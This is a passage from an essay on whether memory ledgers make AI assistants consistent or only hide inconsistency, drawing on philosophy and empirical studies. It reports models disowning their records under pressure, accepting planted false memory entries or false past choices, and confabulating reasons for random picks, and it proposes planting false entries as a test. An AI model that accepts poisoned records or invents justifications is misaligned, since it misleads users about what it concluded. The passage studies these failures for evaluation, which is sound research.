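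The second feature depends partly on speed. When Khan and Lipizzi limited the time for lookups, an agent with a fast store repeated none of its 12 actions, while one whose lookups took an extra 110 milliseconds repeated 7.2 on average. For a party planner, speed matters less than whether a search for "maximum occupancy" finds an entry about capacity.

Automatic acceptance is the least reliable of the four. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when the prompt presented it as the model's own, but that this tendency largely disappeared when the prompt credited the same answer to another model of similar size. The planner may therefore stick to a claim more firmly when its entry begins "you concluded" than when it begins "the assistant concluded", even though the grounds are the same.

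Pressure can also make a model disown its record. Letta, a company that makes software for agents with lasting memory, had one model play a user who tried for up to 20 turns to persuade an agent to disown its memories. Telling the agent to treat the memories as its own reduced the failures, but even the best models sometimes gave way. One agent accepted that a record of a recommendation existed, then added, "This process did not make that recommendation, and shouldn't say it did." Letta has a commercial interest in the result, and it counts some fair descriptions of a model as failures, such as the statement that nothing of it persists after the conversation. But if an assistant talks like this about its advice on the hall, the user can't hold anyone to that advice.

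Entries often lack the fourth feature too, because a separate program may have written them or a model may have inferred them from other entries.

Daniel Weiskopf raises a different objection in *Patrolling the mind's boundaries*. His character Waldo has a patchy memory and writes in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and that its café makes a good latte. He later learns that the museum has been demolished, and remembers this without writing it down. A normal believer would stop believing both sentences, but they remain in Waldo's notebook. Weiskopf argues that notebook entries are not beliefs, because beliefs normally adjust to one another and notebook entries don't. If the entries were beliefs, Waldo would believe both that the museum is on 53rd Street and that it no longer exists, and it would be hard to predict where he would go.

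Weiskopf allows that a notebook could qualify as holding beliefs if its owner checked and updated the other pages after each new entry, by whatever method. A good ledger does roughly that. When the capacity falls from 80 to 60, software like PACMI or Tether finds the conclusions that depended on 80 and marks them as unsettled. So a ledger that records the grounds for its entries is a better candidate than Otto's notebook.

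But this adjustment happens only among the entries. Waldo's problem was a mismatch between his notebook and his head, and a ledger doesn't correct a mismatch between its entries and what the model would answer without it. The charge of concealment therefore still applies even if one accepts the extended mind, though someone who does would call the assistant one believer whose parts don't adjust to each other.

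### One estimate behind many answers

A commitment ledger can conceal more inconsistency in a model that is less consistent without one. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model's answers to differently worded questions reflect a single underlying estimate. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result. They gave nine models 16 prompts for each case, three asking for a probability in different ways and thirteen asking for a decision.

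Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. A model might be given a rule to act if the probability is above 33.3%, a statement that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or a bet that wins two points or loses one. Anyone who wants only the best average result should use the same probability threshold in all three.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that each model has one hidden estimate per case, between 0 and 1, and that each yes-or-no decision depends on it as follows:

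> log-odds of acting = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the estimate

The number *b* must be positive, so a higher estimate always makes action more likely. The model has a 50% chance of acting when the log-odds of its estimate equal −*a*/*b*. For example, if *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 2, the log-odds at that point are −0.4, which is an estimate of about 40%. If the prompt set the threshold at 33.3%, this model would need too high an estimate before it became likely to act.

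They fitted these numbers on some cases. On new cases, they inferred the hidden estimate from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models did much worse. The best models could also report their estimate directly, since the answer to one question about probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

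Wording still affected the weaker models, which often needed a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the decision as a bet. Such effects were mostly absent in the strongest models. A ledger that stored only "40% likely" would not make a weaker model's decisions consistent, because the model could act on that number under one wording and refuse under another.

These results weaken the charge for the best models, whose unaided answers are far from random. But each prompt contained the full description of the patient or game, so the model could work out its estimate again from the same text. It can't do that for the capacity of a hall if the venue's page isn't in the context. A model could also pass the test without having beliefs in any ordinary sense, since a printed table of kidney risks would pass it too. Smolin and Wilder claim only that describing capable models as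 having beliefs helps to predict what they do.

### The model, the character or the conversation

Smolin and Wilder also asked whether an estimate belongs to the model or to one conversation with it. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case without naming a probability. They then started several separate copies from each of five such passages and asked each copy for a probability.

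Copies of a model gave more similar answers when they shared a passage. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which passage it had happened to write. Evidence from one passage still helped predict decisions made after another, so the model contributes something stable, but evidence from the same passage usually predicted them better. A ledger entry that records a judgement may therefore preserve a conclusion that the model would not have reached in another conversation.

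Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, not to the model or the hardware. He says this entity has "quasi-beliefs". A ledger shared by many sessions would presumably make such an entity last longer.

Others attribute beliefs to a character, the person-like figure that a model simulates. Jonathan Birch denies that a character has a lasting mind, because several models may help produce one conversation. Keeling and Street (2026) argue against him that such a mind is possible in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. Smolin and Wilder's experiment compares models with single conversations and doesn't test characters.

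This disagreement about minds affects how results should be reported. If a company replaces the model behind the party planner between the first and second sessions, the planner can still have a record of 80 and of its promise, so the user may reasonably regard it as the same assistant with the same commitments. But its behaviour on unrecorded matters may have changed completely. Reports should therefore state whether a consistency score describes a model, a model with a particular ledger, or one conversation.

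### Commitments without beliefs

Hamblin designed the commitment store so that nobody would have to know what a speaker believes. A defender of ledgers could likewise argue that inner coherence doesn't matter as long as the assistant stands by what it has said.

People distinguish between saying a sentence and vouching for it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. In *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026), twelve language models mostly treated such sentences as odd, but accepted them far more often when the fictional speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. With reasoning switched on, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points, compared with 6 for an ordinary sentence in the same setting.

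The models were judging Robin, so the experiment doesn't show whether they believe their own assertions. But an assistant that repeats a ledger entry may be in much the same position as Robin with her worksheet. If it says "The hall holds 80", it sounds as if it will defend the claim. With a ledger, it can instead say "My note from March gives 80, and I haven't checked it since", which reports the record without vouching for it. An assistant that always uses the first wording invites the mistake that the charge describes.

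Zheng and colleagues also compare two rules for assertion. One permits people to assert only what they believe, and the other only what they have good grounds for. A ledger can't settle whether an assistant follows the first rule, but it can help with the second, because the user can check whether the grounds support the claim.

For promises, public commitment seems to be most of what matters. The user wants the hall booked, and if ordinary code books it once she fixes the date, the model's inner state is irrelevant. The argument is weaker when the model has to carry out the promise itself. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, carried out promises that it had recorded as released. The argument is weaker still when something happens that the entry doesn't cover. If the venue asks for a non-refundable deposit, the ledger contains a promise to book but no rule about deposits. The user is then relying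 on the model's own tendencies, and a perfect record of kept promises is poor evidence about those.

### Training consistency into the model

Another approach, proposed by Pres and colleagues, is to train the model for consistency. Because this changes the model itself, a consistent record could then show a coherent model, depending on what the training rewards.

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to play a patient, a student or a conversation partner. Without this training, models often drifted out of character. For example, a supposedly depressed patient might become cheerful after a few turns of advice. During training, a second model judged whether each line fitted the written description of the character, and the first model received a reward when it did. The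 score on this measure rose by 37.6% for patients, 20.6% for students and 58.5% for open conversation, and stayed high in longer dialogues.

The description remained in the prompt throughout, so the training taught the model to stay consistent with a text in its context, which a ledger also requires. The result doesn't show that the model became more consistent about matters the description leaves out. The improvement was also measured by the same metric that the training rewarded, although human raters confirmed it on a small set of dialogues.

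Abdulhai and colleagues tested models they had not trained and concluded that surface coherence can mask inconsistent beliefs. In open conversation, the models' lines rarely contradicted earlier ones, with scores of 0.90 to 0.99 out of 1. Answers inferred from the dialogue matched the character's description less well, with scores of 0.75 to 0.79. The evidence is thin, because the judging model agreed with human raters on only 49.6% of the items behind the lower scores.

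They acknowledge that their training may penalise justified changes, such as a patient's improvement when the therapy is working. They also leave consistency across sessions to later research. A ledger has an advantage here because a user can withdraw the entry of 80, but nobody can find and delete a single habit that training has spread through a model.

The choice of measure matters even more in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2025). The paper trains a model with 1 billion parameters to give equally informative advice on jobs and investments to men and women who ask the same question. It measures information by entropy, which depends on how evenly a text uses its different symbols:

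> *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is each symbol's share of the text. The training rewards high entropy and a small gap between the answers to the two versions of a question. The average gap fell from 0.06 to zero for jobs and from 0.21 to 0.03 for investments. Neither original gap was statistically significant.

Two answers can have the same entropy and still contradict each other. "The hall holds 80 people" and "The hall holds 60 people" have the same entropy because the 8 and the 6 each appear once. A model could therefore score perfectly on this measure while contradicting itself in every pair of answers. Prabhune and colleagues note that entropy may not capture qualities that users care about, and suggest adding measures of meaning and factual overlap.

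Unlike a ledger, training can in principle change answers that no entry covers. But training on a narrow measure may produce a model that passes that measure but is otherwise as inconsistent as before. To find out, someone would have to test the model on wordings and implications that the training never rewarded.

### Tests that separate repair from concealment

A ledger repairs something if its entries make the assistant more consistent on questions that they don't literally answer. If they only make it repeat itself, they conceal. Several tests follow from this:

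| Test | Sign of repair | Sign of concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the ledger and ask what no entry answers | The assistant was more consistent with the ledger | The ledger made no difference |
| Ask about an unrecorded implication | With 60 on record, it advises against inviting 70 | It repeats 60 but plans tables for 70 |
| Reword the question | It gives the same figure | The figure changes when the search misses the entry |
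| Fork the conversation before the first entry | The copies agree | The copies split, and the ledger keeps whichever answer came first |
| Plant a false entry | It notices the clash with the venue's page | It repeats the entry and defends it |
| Publish the unaided answers and the rate of corrections | The checks change few answers | The checks change many answers that users never see |

Researchers have run versions of all but the last, though apparently never the whole set on one ledger.

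*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) formalizes the removal test. It compares an agent in a world that contains traces of the past with the same agent in a copy where those traces are unreliable. If the agent needs more internal capacity to reach its goal in the copy, it has moved memory outside itself. A drop in performance therefore shows that the agent depends on the record, as Otto does. It is more useful to compare answers to unrecorded questions, and BeliefBank comes closest to this. Macaw's new answers were more consistent when the prompt included relevant earlier answers, which is a sign of repair. The solver's larger gain doesn't count here because it came from correcting stored answers.

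*STALE* tested implications, and even the best model it tested mostly accepted questions that assumed an outdated fact. Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts test rewording thoroughly, but on models without a ledger. A test of models with a ledger would also have to include wordings that are likely to make the ledger search fail.

Baldelli and colleagues forked conversations to look for secret words, and Smolin and Wilder did so for estimates. For a ledger, the best place to fork is just before the assistant writes an entry. If nine out of ten copies say that the hall suits the guests, the entry records a settled judgement. If the copies split evenly, the entry records a chance answer, which the assistant will repeat in every later session as confidently as a settled one.

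Kwon and Jiang and colleagues planted false entries in memories. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) did something similar within a conversation by telling fifteen models that they had made a choice they had not made. Six almost always objected. For four others, the response depended heavily on whether their first reply had included reasons. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false choice 1.5% of the time when its first reply included reasons and 51.7% when it gave only the choice, even though that reply was still in the context. This is another reason for a ledger to store the grounds for each commitment.

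Smaller alterations are harder to detect. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), software replaced a word in a model's reply as the model was writing it. Some of the 19 models remarked on something odd in up to 46% of replies, but they blamed a typo, a joke or the user. No model correctly identified more than 1.3% of the substitutions.

Asking the assistant to explain an entry is not a reliable check either. When Shkolnikov had models pick one of ten options at random and then asked why, their explanations changed to fit whichever option they had picked. A planner could presumably justify a planted 80 just as fluently. The test is more informative when the false entry conflicts with something the assistant can look up.

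The last test requires only an accurate record of how often checks changed the model's answers. Kassner et al. and Salla et al. published scores for both the unaided model and the full system, but these averages don't show how often a check changed an answer. Suppose two assistants each contradict themselves in 1% of the replies that users see. If checks altered 2% of the first assistant's replies and 30% of the second's, the second is much riskier when the ledger has no entry to check against.

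A low correction rate isn't enough by itself, because an assistant that copies a wrong entry every time will show no corrections. A check that compares answers only with the record can reject true answers, as Chen and colleagues' consistency check did. Developers should also publish how many corrections an outside source, such as the venue's page, later confirmed.
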